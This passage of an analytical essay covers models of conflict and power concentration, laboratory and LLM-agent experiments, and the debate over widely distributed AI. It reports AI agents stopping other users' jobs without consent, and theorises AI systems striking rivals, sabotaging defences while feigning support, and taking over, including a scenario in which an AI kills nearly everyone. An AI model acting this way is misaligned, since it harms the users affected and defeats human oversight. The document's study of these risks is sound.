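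Missiles probably fail the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, and half of the missiles that get past hit the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit, a hundred produce ten and a thousand produce a hundred, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. A wall of interceptors would prevent this, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think a wall is more plausible against swarms of attacking drones, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn, but they regard the outcome as uncertain.

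Some weak points can be watched but not repaired. Better methods of finding them tend to help the attacker, because the defender has more places to watch with the same number of guards. Against deception, better checking eventually favors a bank that can compare a message with a secure record. But if the bank can only judge whether the message looks genuine, a forger with equally good tools can eventually make a perfect fake.

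Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and software looks like a poor guide to them. One software fix can protect millions of copies at almost no cost per copy, whereas a vaccine has to reach each person. Learning that people are susceptible to a disease doesn't make them less so, and there is no fixed set of possible diseases for defenders to work through. Better detection and faster vaccine production would help, but a contagious disease can spread from people the defenders haven't reached yet, so a few gaps in protection may do disproportionate damage.

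## Whether dispersed power stays dispersed

A large number of similarly powerful actors can shrink to a few even if nobody intends it. In Hirshleifer's model of conflict over land, this happens when the decisiveness parameter exceeds 1. In other models, actors can build power slowly, lose it through neglect, strike early, join forces or sell protection. Those models also keep power spread among many strong actors only under particular conditions.

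### Power that needs upkeep

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, treats power as a stock that decays without repairs, like a building. It can consist of weapons, lobbying capacity or political connections. In each period, N actors compete for a prize worth 1, such as public funds, and each actor's chance of winning follows the difference form:

p = e^(kx) / (the sum of e^(kx) over all actors)

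Here x is an actor's power and k is decisiveness. Power decays by a fixed amount each year and cannot exceed a cap. Costs are convex, so building power twice as fast costs more than twice as much, and nobody can get far ahead quickly. Each actor lives for one period, cares only about that period's prize and leaves its power to a successor.

An extra unit of power is worth k × p × (1 − p) to its holder. This value is largest when the holder's chance of winning, p, is one half, and small when the holder is almost sure to win or lose. Close rivals therefore push each other to build more power, which Papazyan calls the Red Queen effect. Actors who are far behind give up, and a leader without serious rivals relaxes. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

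Suppose three actors hold 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 units of power. As in one of Papazyan's simulations, k is 4, the cap is 1 and power decays by 0.1 a year. When an actor is just replacing the power it loses to decay, another unit costs 0.3, or more if the actor holds less than half a unit. The leader wins 79 percent of the time, and one more unit is worth 0.67 to it, so its power grows by about 0.12 a year. One more unit is worth only 0.38 to each of the others, and their power shrinks by 0.07 a year. Even without the extra cost, they would grow by only 0.03 a year and fall further behind.

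Papazyan proves that such a society can settle in only four ways: everyone holds maximum power, no one holds any, a few hold the maximum while the rest hold none (oligarchy), or one actor alone has power (dictatorship).

### Why equality at full strength breaks down

When all N actors are at the cap, each wins with probability 1/N, so one more unit of power is worth k(N − 1)/N². The actors stay equal only while that value exceeds upkeep, which is 0.3 in the example.

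| Number of actors | Value of one more unit when all are at the cap | Does equality at the cap last? | Power of a lone dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.89 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.64 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.31 | Yes | 1 |
| 13 | 0.28 | No | 1 |
| 100 | 0.04 | No | 1 |

With 13 or more actors, each actor's chance of winning is too small to justify staying strong. A dictator, by contrast, holds more power as the group grows, because each powerless actor still has a tiny chance of winning and these chances add up.

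An oligarchy can survive in a large group because each oligarch faces only a few equals. If the cap is very high, the example allows up to 12 oligarchs, the same as the limit on equality. The paper's formula gives 26, but this seems to be an algebra error, because with 20 oligarchs one more unit would be worth only 0.19 to each, less than the 0.3 needed to keep it.

Papazyan presents this as the mechanism behind the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that power in any large group ends up with a few people.

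### The narrow corridor

The model most similar to this one has only two players. As Papazyan describes it, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2023) have a state and its civil society build power under the difference form with convex costs, and a player below a certain level of power faces extra costs. Competition makes both strong if they are roughly balanced, but if one is far ahead, the other gives up and the leader dominates. Acemoglu and Robinson call the balanced region the narrow corridor.

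In the example with k = 4, two actors who each hold more than half a unit are in the corridor if the gap between them is below about 0.6. Both then build, the leader reaches the cap, and the follower catches up. With a wider gap, neither finds upkeep worthwhile, and the weaker one eventually loses everything.

Papazyan's version changes three of their conclusions. As the number of actors grows, the corridor narrows and eventually closes. Power can concentrate even when strong actors have no cost advantage. A dictator can also be as strong as the members of an equal society. In the two-player model, by contrast, a state that dominates its society is always weaker than one that has to compete with it.

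### How far the result reaches

Papazyan concludes that only dictatorships and small oligarchies are stable in large societies. But the paper's conditions also allow a society where everyone is equal and no one holds power, which is much like unarmed peace. This outcome is stable if the first unit of power is worth no more than it costs. In the paper's example, that unit costs 0.75, so groups of four or more can stay unarmed.

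If a hundred actors all start close to the cap, one more unit of power is worth about 0.04 to each of them, so they all let their power decay to zero. To profit from staying strong, an actor would need a lead of about 0.54 units over all the others, compared with 0.02 in a group of 13. So equality at the cap probably gives way to a few strong actors when the group is just above the threshold size, but it may give way to disarmament when the group is much larger.

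A higher cap on power can also leave one actor holding all of it. With three or more actors below the cap, an extra unit of power is always worth most to the strongest one. The leader's advantage therefore grows until it reaches the cap, and only then can the others catch up. Suppose three actors start with 0.35, 0.3 and 0.3 units, and there is no extra penalty for being weak. With a cap of 1, the leader reaches the cap in about three years, about 0.2 units ahead, and the others then catch up. With a cap of 2, the gap grows to 0.6 before the leader reaches the cap. The others give up, and the leader ends up alone with 0.78 units.

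In this calculation, which is not in the paper, a cap on how much power anyone may hold keeps power dispersed. Papazyan suggests that raising the cap may help equality by reducing upkeep, but this applies only to societies that are already nearly equal.

The result also depends on the prize, which the basic model fixes at 1 however many actors compete for it. In an extension, Papazyan lets the prize grow with the population, and equality at the cap can then last in a group of any size. In the example, a prize of 0.1 per actor is enough to sustain equality in any group of five or more. A prize above about 0.19 per actor also ends dictatorship in large groups, because it makes building power worthwhile for powerless actors. Papazyan cites evidence that population size has no systematic effect on income per head, so a prize in proportion to population seems more realistic than a fixed one. The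 basic model's result therefore depends less on the number of actors than on their having to share a fixed prize.

Papazyan writes that the results do not depend on the difference form and hold under mild conditions. One of these is that extra power becomes more valuable to an actor the more it already has, as long as it isn't the strongest. The ratio form violates this condition when m is 1 or less, because the first units of power then count most. With m = 1 and the same upkeep cost of 0.3, equal actors settle at a lower level of power instead of the cap:

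x = (N − 1)/(0.3 × N²)

This is 0.83 units each for two actors, 0.24 for thirteen and 0.03 for a hundred. If one actor gets slightly ahead, its lead shrinks, however many actors there are. When m is above 1, equality is stable only if N is below m/(m − 1) + 1, which allows at most three actors at m = 1.5. These results are also new, and the dividing line falls at the same decisiveness as in Hirshleifer's model. Nobody knows whether the difference form or a ratio form with low m better describes an actual society.

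Papazyan's claim that today's concentration of power will not correct itself goes further than the model supports. The paper doesn't fit the model to data, and it notes that if actors are patient enough, equality at the cap becomes the only stable outcome.

### Producers, cheats and fighters

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* models a whole population instead of solving for each actor's best choice. Each of 10,000 players on a grid interacts with four neighbors as a cooperator, a defector or a fighter. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns more than 1 (the temptation), and the cooperator earns nothing. A fighter forces a contest in which both players stake part of their wealth and the winner takes the loser's stake, with the ratio form setting each player's chance of winning. Players tend to copy richer neighbors, and everyone loses 10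 percent of their wealth each round.

At m = 0.45, if players stake at least about 40 percent of their wealth on fights, fighters survive alongside cooperators and drive out defectors. When players stake 70 percent, this holds up to a temptation of about 1.8, well beyond the point at which defectors would otherwise start to spread. At higher temptations, cooperation usually collapses, and everyone's wealth disappears because only cooperators create it.

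Fighters do better when contests are less decisive. At m = 0.1 or 0.25, they survive with smaller stakes. Above about m = 0.6, they die out whatever they stake, and only cooperators and defectors remain. The simulations give the same result at m = 1.5, 2.5 and 5.

High decisiveness therefore protects producers here, although it destroys the balance in Hirshleifer's model. Cooperators are richer than fighters on average, and a more decisive contest favors the richer side. A fighter also takes only a stake, not a neighbor's place on the grid, and its winnings soon decay. Without that decay, fighters take over in almost every simulated case where players stake more than a quarter of their wealth, and production stops. Lasting gains from fighting seem to do more damage than decisiveness alone.

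### A race between the leader and the next in line

An actor that gets ahead may not wait for its rivals to give up. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, ask whether the future will belong to one extremely capable AI system or to several, which they think would be safer for people. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model measures everything in time. The second system starts some time after the first (the lag). The first system needs a certain time to prepare an attack that permanently disables its rival, and the second needs a certain time to prepare a defense that stops any attack. The first system ends up alone if

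attack time < lag + defense time

If an attack takes 100 days, a defense 50 and the lag is 51, the first system strikes on day 100, one day before the second is ready. If a resource shortage makes both attack and defense take 50 percent longer but doesn't change the lag, the attack takes 150 days and the defense is ready after 126, so both systems survive.

Scarcity helps only if attacking takes longer than defending. If defending takes longer, the leader wins at any speed. The lag matters more when systems are faster. For example, if an attack takes 200 days, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51, both systems survive, because the second system's defense is ready after 101 days. If attack and defense become ten times faster and the lag doesn't change, the attack takes 20 days, the second system's defense is ready only after 56, and the leader wins.

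Because nobody knows the lag, the attack time or the defense time, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defense time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defense time, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. They provisionally think it fairly likely that defense takes longer than attack and that the lag exceeds the attack time. Either condition would leave one winner. Their argument about defense relies on the attacker's early edge in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but that edge can disappear as spending grows.

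In the simple model the leader always attacks. In a later version, the leader attacks if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, leaving the rival alone 60 and a failed attack 40. The leader then attacks if its chance of success is above one in three. If retaliation would make a failed attack worth nothing, the chance must be above three in five. The authors expect the leader to attack almost always unless failure would do it great harm.

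The second system can also attack, but it succeeds only if attack time plus lag is shorter than the leader's defense time. When neither system knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend. Sole victory is also harder when there are more systems, since the leader must beat all of them.

But the leader may still beat most of its rivals. Suppose an attack takes 80 days and a defense 50, and 99 rivals start at random times during the 100 days after the leader starts. The leader can disable every rival that starts more than 30 days after it, which leaves about 30 of the 99. Power is then much less dispersed, though no single actor holds all of it.

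The model's main weakness is that it leaves out bargaining. Two systems that could make binding agreements might divide the future between them and save the cost of a fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the weaker system has no reason to make concessions, because the leader would still gain by attacking afterward. This is a commitment problem, which need not lead to war if war destroys enough. How much is enough depends on decisiveness. If b is the share of resources that survives a war and δ is the weight of the second period, equal rivals in a two-period model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas work out prefer a war that eliminates one of them when

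b > (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2)

When both periods count equally, rivals fight if war destroys less than 20 percent of resources at m = 1, or less than 11 percent at m = 0.5. If war would destroy 15 percent, they would therefore fight at m = 1, leaving one actor, and settle at m = 0.5, leaving two. Less decisive contests (lower m) favor peace because rivals who settle spend less on arms, so they would save less by eliminating each other.

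The choice of actions is also very simple. A real leader could steal its rival's technology, buy up scarce equipment or recruit allies, which would probably make it even stronger. A real follower might retaliate after a strike or prepare in secret. Defenses rarely stop every attack forever. With several AI systems of similar strength, gradual erosion like that in Papazyan's model may therefore matter as much as a single decisive strike.

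### Alliances

Weaker actors can also join forces against a stronger one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas examine how such coalitions form. A coalition that wins the prize must then divide it, which can start a second fight.

Suppose four equal actors compete for a fixed prize of 100 at m = 1. If each fights alone, they spend 75 in total, and each expects a net gain of 6.25. If they instead form two pairs, the members of each pair combine their arms, and the winning pair's members then fight each other for the prize. Each member expects to gain only 25 from that last fight, so the two pairs together spend 12.5 on the fight between them. The two winners then spend 50 fighting each other. Total spending falls from 75 to 62.5, and each actor's expected gain rises to about 9.4.

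Most of the fighting now takes place inside the alliance. If the winners could trust each other to split the prize evenly, total spending would be 25 and each actor could expect 18.75.

Even that arrangement is fragile, because each pair has a reason to split up. If one does, its two members each fight for the whole prize. A member of the other pair can win at most half of it and would rather leave the fighting to its partner, so that pair stays out. The two who split spend 25 each and expect to gain 25, but once both pairs split, everyone again expects to gain only 6.25. The example assumes that the strength of an alliance is the sum of its members' forces. An air force and a navy may achieve more together than apart, which would give allies a better reason to stay together, and a common enemy may do the same.

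### When protectors become rulers

A producer can pay someone stronger for protection instead of finding an ally. A protector with enough force to keep out raiders can also use that force against its customers. If it keeps out all rivals and collects regular payments, it is much like a state.

The guns-and-butter model gives a rough idea of what protection is worth. At m = 1, two equal producers with 100 units each put half of the total into arms. If a guard that costs 20 units could secure both producers' property, they would stop arming and have 180 units left to consume instead of 100.

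Who gets the extra 80 depends on who controls the guard. If the producers run it themselves and share the cost, each has 90. A ruler who controls the guard can tax each producer down to the 50 it would have without protection, pay for the guard and keep the extra 80. Output is as high as under self-government, but the producers gain nothing.

A protector raises the total available to consume only if it saves more resources on arms than it uses. If only a tenth of each producer's output were at risk, the two producers would put 10 units into arms between them, so a guard that used 20 would leave less to consume. Such a protector would take a share of output without adding to the total, even if it never harmed its customers.

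Competition between protectors can make this worse. Suppose several lords fight at m = 1 for the right to collect the 100 units of tax, and their own arms replace the 20-unit guard.

| Arrangement | Spent on arms or guards | Left to consume, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No protector | 100 | 100 |
| Producers' own guard | 20 | 180 |
| One ruler | 20 | 180 |
| Two rival lords | 50 | 150 |
| Ten rival lords | 90 | 110 |
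| A hundred rival lords | 99 | 101 |

With a hundred lords, almost nothing remains of the gain from protection. Konrad and Skaperdas (2012) reach a similar conclusion in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*. In their model, self-government is best for the population but hard to sustain, and competition among lords can waste everything that collective protection saves. Competition would be closer to an ordinary market if lords could attract customers with lower taxes instead of fighting over them, but customers who can't leave wouldn't benefit.

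How long a ruler expects to stay in power also affects how much they take. If farmers must keep 30 units of grain as seed to grow 100 next year, a lord who expects to stay has a reason to leave them the seed, while one who expects to lose the territory within months may take it. Rivalry between lords can therefore reduce output both by diverting resources to arms and by shortening the time lords expect to rule.

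Self-government is also vulnerable, because the producers in the example have disarmed and the guard has not. They could limit the guard by keeping some arms, but this would use up part of the gain. In Acemoglu and Robinson's corridor, a society limits the state by building up its own power as the state grows stronger. In the two-actor example, this works while the gap in power stays below 0.6, but a society that disarms completely and trusts its protector would be well outside the corridor.

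## Laboratory tests with people and AI agents

Economists have tested several of these models by paying people, mostly students, to play them, and researchers have recently run similar games with AI agents. When a game makes fighting more rewarding, people generally fight more, as in the models. But they usually spend more on fighting than the equilibrium amount and sometimes settle in games whose equilibrium is to fight.

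### Producers, predators and a government

In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) had groups of ten University of Pittsburgh undergraduates play 30 rounds. In each round, every player chose to be a producer or a predator, under neutral labels such as "Type A". Predators spent all their time taking from producers, who divided their time between production and defense in steps of 10 percentage points. Producers kept a share D/(D + θP) of their output, where D is hours of defense per hour of production, P is the number of predators per producer, and θ is attack effectiveness, which was set high at 3.4.

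If all ten produced and nobody defended, each would earn $6.00 a round, but a lone predator among them would take everything and earn $54.00. In equilibrium, seven players are predators and the other three spend 70 percent of their time on defense. Predators then earn $0.60 a round and producers $0.41.

Three groups played this version. Three other groups had an eleventh player, the government agent, who moved first and set the share of time every producer had to spend on defense. The agent earned the same as a producer. Once defense takes 80 percent of producers' time, production pays better than predation, so in equilibrium the agent chooses 80 percent, nobody preys and everyone earns $1.20.

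| Average over the last ten rounds | No government: equilibrium | No government: result | Government: equilibrium | Government: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers' time spent on defense | 70% | 56% | 80% | 79% |
| Predators, out of ten players | 7 | 7.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

Without a government, two of the groups came very close to the equilibrium. In the third, producers spent only 29 percent of their time on defense, and an average of 8.5 players were predators. In two of its 30 rounds, all ten players chose predation, so there was nothing to take. Even so, this group earned about 15 percent more in the last ten rounds than it would have in equilibrium, because its few producers spent most of their time producing.

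In the last ten rounds without a government, 17 of the 30 players switched between predation and production, 11 always chose predation and two always chose production. Players often chose production when their own forecasts implied that predation would earn them more, so some of the production was either a mistake or not self-interested in the way the model assumes.

The government agents needed about ten rounds to settle on 80 percent. All three later tried 70 percent, hoping the others would keep producing, but each time four to eight players turned to predation.

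This government was unusually benign because it could not keep anything for itself, unlike the rulers in the models of protection, and its announcements were binding. The design also changed two things at once. It required all producers to defend equally, and it let predators see the level of defense before they chose. Visible defenses can deter attack without any ruler, so part of the improvement may have come from the order of moves. Duffy and Kim suggest a version in which the agent only recommends a level of defense, which would help separate the two effects.

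### Unequal pairs and repeated play

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 people. Each member of a pair split their resources between producing a joint income and fighting for a share of it. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly. According to Duffy and Kim's summary, people produced less when the rules made fighting more effective. Under some rules, the two incomes also ended up closer together than the starting resources had been, which fits the prediction that a poorer side gains ground unless decisiveness, m, is too high.

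Duffy and Kim also describe a 2001 experiment by Carter and Anderton, in which a defender chose how much to spend on defense and a raider saw this choice before deciding whether to prey. As in the fortification model, predation increased when attack was more effective relative to defense.

Repeated play can reduce fighting. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues had groups divide their effort between production and appropriation. Appropriation fell considerably with repeated play because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a good deal of conflict. But McBride and Skaperdas found that people became more likely to fight as the future became more important, probably because a victory in their game had lasting effects.

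Lasting gains also affect whether power concentrates. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment in which six players competed repeatedly for prizes. It compares a version with patronage, in which winning made later wins more likely, with one in which winning made them less likely. With patronage, the top player won almost half of the prizes and the bottom player won 2 percent. In the other version, they won 20 and 13 percent. Inequality under patronage was still lower than in the model's equilibrium.

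### When equal strength leads to a settlement

Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014), in *Parity Promotes Peace*, had 180 students compete in pairs for a prize of 100 francs, worth $4. Each student played 15 periods against one rival and 15 against another, as the stronger side in one set and the weaker side in the other. The contest followed the ratio form with m = 1, but the stronger side's spending counted four times as much as its rival's in some sessions and 1.5 times as much in others.

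In half of the sessions, the two players could first agree to a binding coin flip for the prize. If either refused, they fought. The coin flip was worth 50 francs to each side on average. In equilibrium, fighting is worth 64 francs to the stronger side when its advantage is 4 to 1, so it should always refuse the flip. When its advantage is 1.5 to 1, fighting is worth only 36 francs to it, so both sides should accept.

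| | Strengths 4 to 1 | Strengths 1.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair's spending in equilibrium | 32 | 48 |
| Pair's actual spending, no coin available | 45 | 55 |
| Use of the coin in equilibrium | 0% | 100% |
| Actual use of the coin | 40% | 63% |
| Left of the prize after spending, no coin available | 55 | 45 |
| Left of the prize after spending, coin available | 76 | 76 |

Pairs of similar strength therefore settled more often than unequal pairs, but the gap was far smaller than the equilibrium prediction. When a fight broke out, the stronger player had usually chosen it. Many strong players may have accepted the coin flip at 4 to 1 partly because refusing gained them so little. The gain was 14 francs, or 56 cents, in equilibrium, and about 7 francs if both sides overspent as much as pairs did without a coin flip.

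A fair coin flip is also a poor offer to a much stronger side. At a strength ratio of 4 to 1, a coin that favored the stronger side 80 percent of the time would be worth 80 to that side and 20 to the other, while fighting would be worth 64 and 4. This agrees with Fearon's point that lopsided pairs also have deals that both sides prefer to war.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that the balance of power did not affect the likelihood of conflict when players responded to an outside proposal. When players made their own demands, imbalance led to more conflict. Equal power therefore seems to reduce conflict mainly when rivals have to work out the terms themselves.

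A balance of power also kept the peace in an experiment by Abbink and co-authors (2019). Two players could buy weapons in every round, and the one with more could pay to launch a strike that almost wiped out the other's ability to earn. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, perhaps because neither could be sure of having more. Trade reduced the risk of a strike but did not necessarily prevent an arms race.

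Overspending is common in these experiments. Without a coin, pairs in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment spent 41 percent more than the equilibrium amount at 4 to 1 and 15 percent more at 1.5 to 1. The paper cites two reviews of contest experiments that report the same general pattern. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, let people choose between production and protection before they bargained. Most invested too much in preparing for disagreement, yet many then compromised even when fighting would have paid more. If people outside the laboratory behave the same way, the guns-and-butter model understates how much rivals arm, and bargaining models overstate how readily they fight.

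### Small stakes, few players and fixed rules

The stakes were small. Participants in Kimbrough and colleagues' experiment earned $24.90 on average, including a $20 participation fee. Nobody faced ruin, whereas in many of the models the loser falls below the viability minimum or is eliminated. Small stakes could make people more willing to fight for fun or to be generous, so the direction in which the amount of fighting changes is more trustworthy than the exact amount.

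The groups were also small. Duffy and Kim's largest had eleven people, which is weak evidence about how a hundred actors would behave. They had only three groups of each kind, so even a perfect separation between the two kinds could not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level on their test.

The experimenters set θ and the strengths, and the software enforced the rules, so no player could invent a weapon, hide output, leave the group or ignore the coin. The experiments can therefore test whether people behave roughly as a model implies for given parameters, but they can't show what θ or m is in any real conflict.

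### Language models that can attack or hold back

AI agents are cheap to run in large numbers, so researchers can vary such games more easily. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games. All the agents in a game used the same language model, either GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet or Google's Gemini. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking alone, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while another attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, and the agents knew this limit in only one version.

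| Version | Games ending in war, all models | Games ending in war, Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown end | 65% | 0% |
| Three agents, unknown end | 81% | 30% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% | 100% |
| Two agents that can send messages, unknown end | 43% | 0% |

When the agents knew which period would be the last, the result matched backward induction, a standard argument in game theory. Attacking is better in the last period whatever the other agent does, so holding back in the period before brings no benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. War broke out in the first period in 60 of the 80 games.

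Adding a third agent may not have made the three models other than Sonnet much more fearful. They fought in 87 percent of their two-agent games and 98 percent of their three-agent games, but if agents attacked independently and with the same probability in both versions, the extra agent alone would raise the share to about 95 percent. Sonnet's behavior clearly changed, since it attacked in the three-agent version but never in the two-agent version.

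How often agents fought depended more on the model than on the number of agents. Across all four versions, GPT-5 fought in 96 percent of its games and Sonnet in 33 percent. Models can also give different advice on the same dilemma. In a scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a defense minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them rapidly. Grok 4.1 Fast suggested accelerating deployment, and Opus 4.5 suggested limits.

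Messages reduced war even though they were not binding. Some GPT-5 agents proposed that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it one round ahead. But the remaining wars were more often one-sided, with only one agent attacking in 27 of 34 wars, compared with 25 of 52 without messages.

The close match with theory may partly come from the models' training text. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models reproduce textbook solutions to famous games from that text instead of working them out as people do. Gemini's written reasoning in Chupilkin's game does mention backward induction before applying it. If Teo is right, the results are weak evidence about conflicts that don't resemble a textbook example. Chupilkin's agents also never choose how much to arm, so the game cannot test the contest formulas.

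Teo reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found none on Tullock contests, so whether AI agents overspend in them as people do remains an open question. The nearest evidence comes from auctions. People tend to bid too much in sealed-bid auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. But in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that most language models that erred bid too little. Their three main models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. The one reasoning model they tested bid almost exactly at equilibrium.

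In *Not Yet* (2026), people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields.

An older simulation, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), resembles Duffy and Kim's experiment, except that the ruler emerges during play. AI agents could rob one another, trade, or submit to another agent after a robbery. Conflict was frequent at first, but agreements to submit spread until all the agents answered, directly or through others, to a single sovereign. The simulation follows Thomas Hobbes's account of how a state arises, which will have been in any language model's training data, so Teo's objection applies here too.

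### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Most AI agents work for somebody, and their users may compete for the same resource without intending to fight. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

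| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' overnight computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, assistants arranged shared meals and trips. The single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

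The closest thing to predation occurred in the computing setting, where 4 to 16 agents shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Agents using the GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with takeovers usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without them, probably because some of the computing moved to more valuable jobs. In the contest models, by contrast, taking only redistributes output and uses up resources. The users whose jobs were stopped still lost out. An AI judge decided whether consent had been given, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgments.

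Inaction seems to have done more damage. When teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent with Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent with GPT-5.6-sol. In the meal and trip setting, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46 percent from simply rerunning them.

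Other simple changes closed much of the gap. In the computing setting, adding a leader agent improved results at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. For AI agents, this partly answers the question Duffy and Kim left open about a government that only recommends. In the clinic, instructions such as to book the patient before ending the call raised Opus 5's team from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent.

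These results suggest that the teams failed mostly because they coordinated poorly. The results are weak evidence about rivals with a strong interest in taking from each other, because the scenarios left room for useful compromises and no agent could build up power from one run to the next. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces outside the laboratory may not have a team lead.

Agents that run on the same model can also hinder each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups that ran on the model Sol averaged 6.0 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number and fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. Giving agents different numbers also helped Gemini groups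 but had no effect on Haiku groups, whose agents all chose the same option in every condition.

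## The dispute over widely distributed AI, read through the models

The dispute over whether many or few actors should hold advanced AI is mostly about quantities that the models take as given. Supporters of wide distribution usually expect defense to take few resources, while supporters of concentration expect at least some attacks to have no defense. Nobody has measured attack effectiveness (θ) or decisiveness (m) for conflicts fought with advanced AI, so the models can show the conditions under which each position would be right, but not whether those conditions hold.

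### Defense that doesn't need a ruler

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes one of the best-known cases for dispersal. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies, such as air filters, quickly made vaccines and secure software, that protect people without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks decentralized politics does best where defense is easy, and he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest, where defense is hard.

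That prediction combines two things that are separate in the models. A high θ makes raids profitable and means that defense takes more resources. But one actor absorbs the rest only if a lead in fighting produces a bigger lead, which in Hirshleifer's struggle over land requires decisiveness above 1. Power could therefore stay dispersed even where attacks are easy, with everyone poor and often raided.

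Buterin applies his argument to AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI system that its makers wrongly trust kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this scenario while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant detection by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5. He thinks the combined factor of 18 would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be barely enough, and only if nearly everyone had the equipment.

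He doesn't claim such defenses would be perfect. A high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. Similarly, in the later version of the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the leader attacks only if its chance of success is high enough.

Buterin also gives three conditions. The leading AI must not control everyone's physical security, it must not be able to hack all defenses at once, and it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. The fortification model assumes all three hold, because the defender always controls the wall. If the raider could switch the wall off, it would give no protection at any θ.

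Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, questions these conditions. If the strongest AI systems all have bad aims, he expects them to sabotage the defensive projects that matter and make a show of funding the others. He also thinks a six-month lead is probably too long for the defenders to make up. Tom Davidson replies there that building physical infrastructure takes years, so defenders six months behind would probably be fine.

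In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the same lag does more harm when attack and defense take less time to prepare. So Davidson is probably right if an attack requires factories, and Kokotajlo is probably right if it mostly requires software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic, asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before the problem appeared. This is only one case, but deterrence by fortification does require the fortifications to be in place beforehand. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) considers a rapid "blitz" that exploits existing weaknesses and a slower takeover in which AI spreads through society before a coordinated strike. The slower route gives defenders more time, but by the end the attacker may be running some of their defenses.

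### Several AI systems or one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for several AI systems begins with a thought experiment in which each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's goals. If a single system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be friendly, and people will have allies. People could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The two philosophers tentatively prefer several systems, but admit that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between them.

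The contest formula supports this argument less than one might expect. Suppose ten equally strong systems, one of them friendly, fight for everything with fixed forces. The table shows the friendly system's chance of winning under the ratio form.

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other nine fight separately | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The other nine combine their forces | 25% | 10% | 1.2% |

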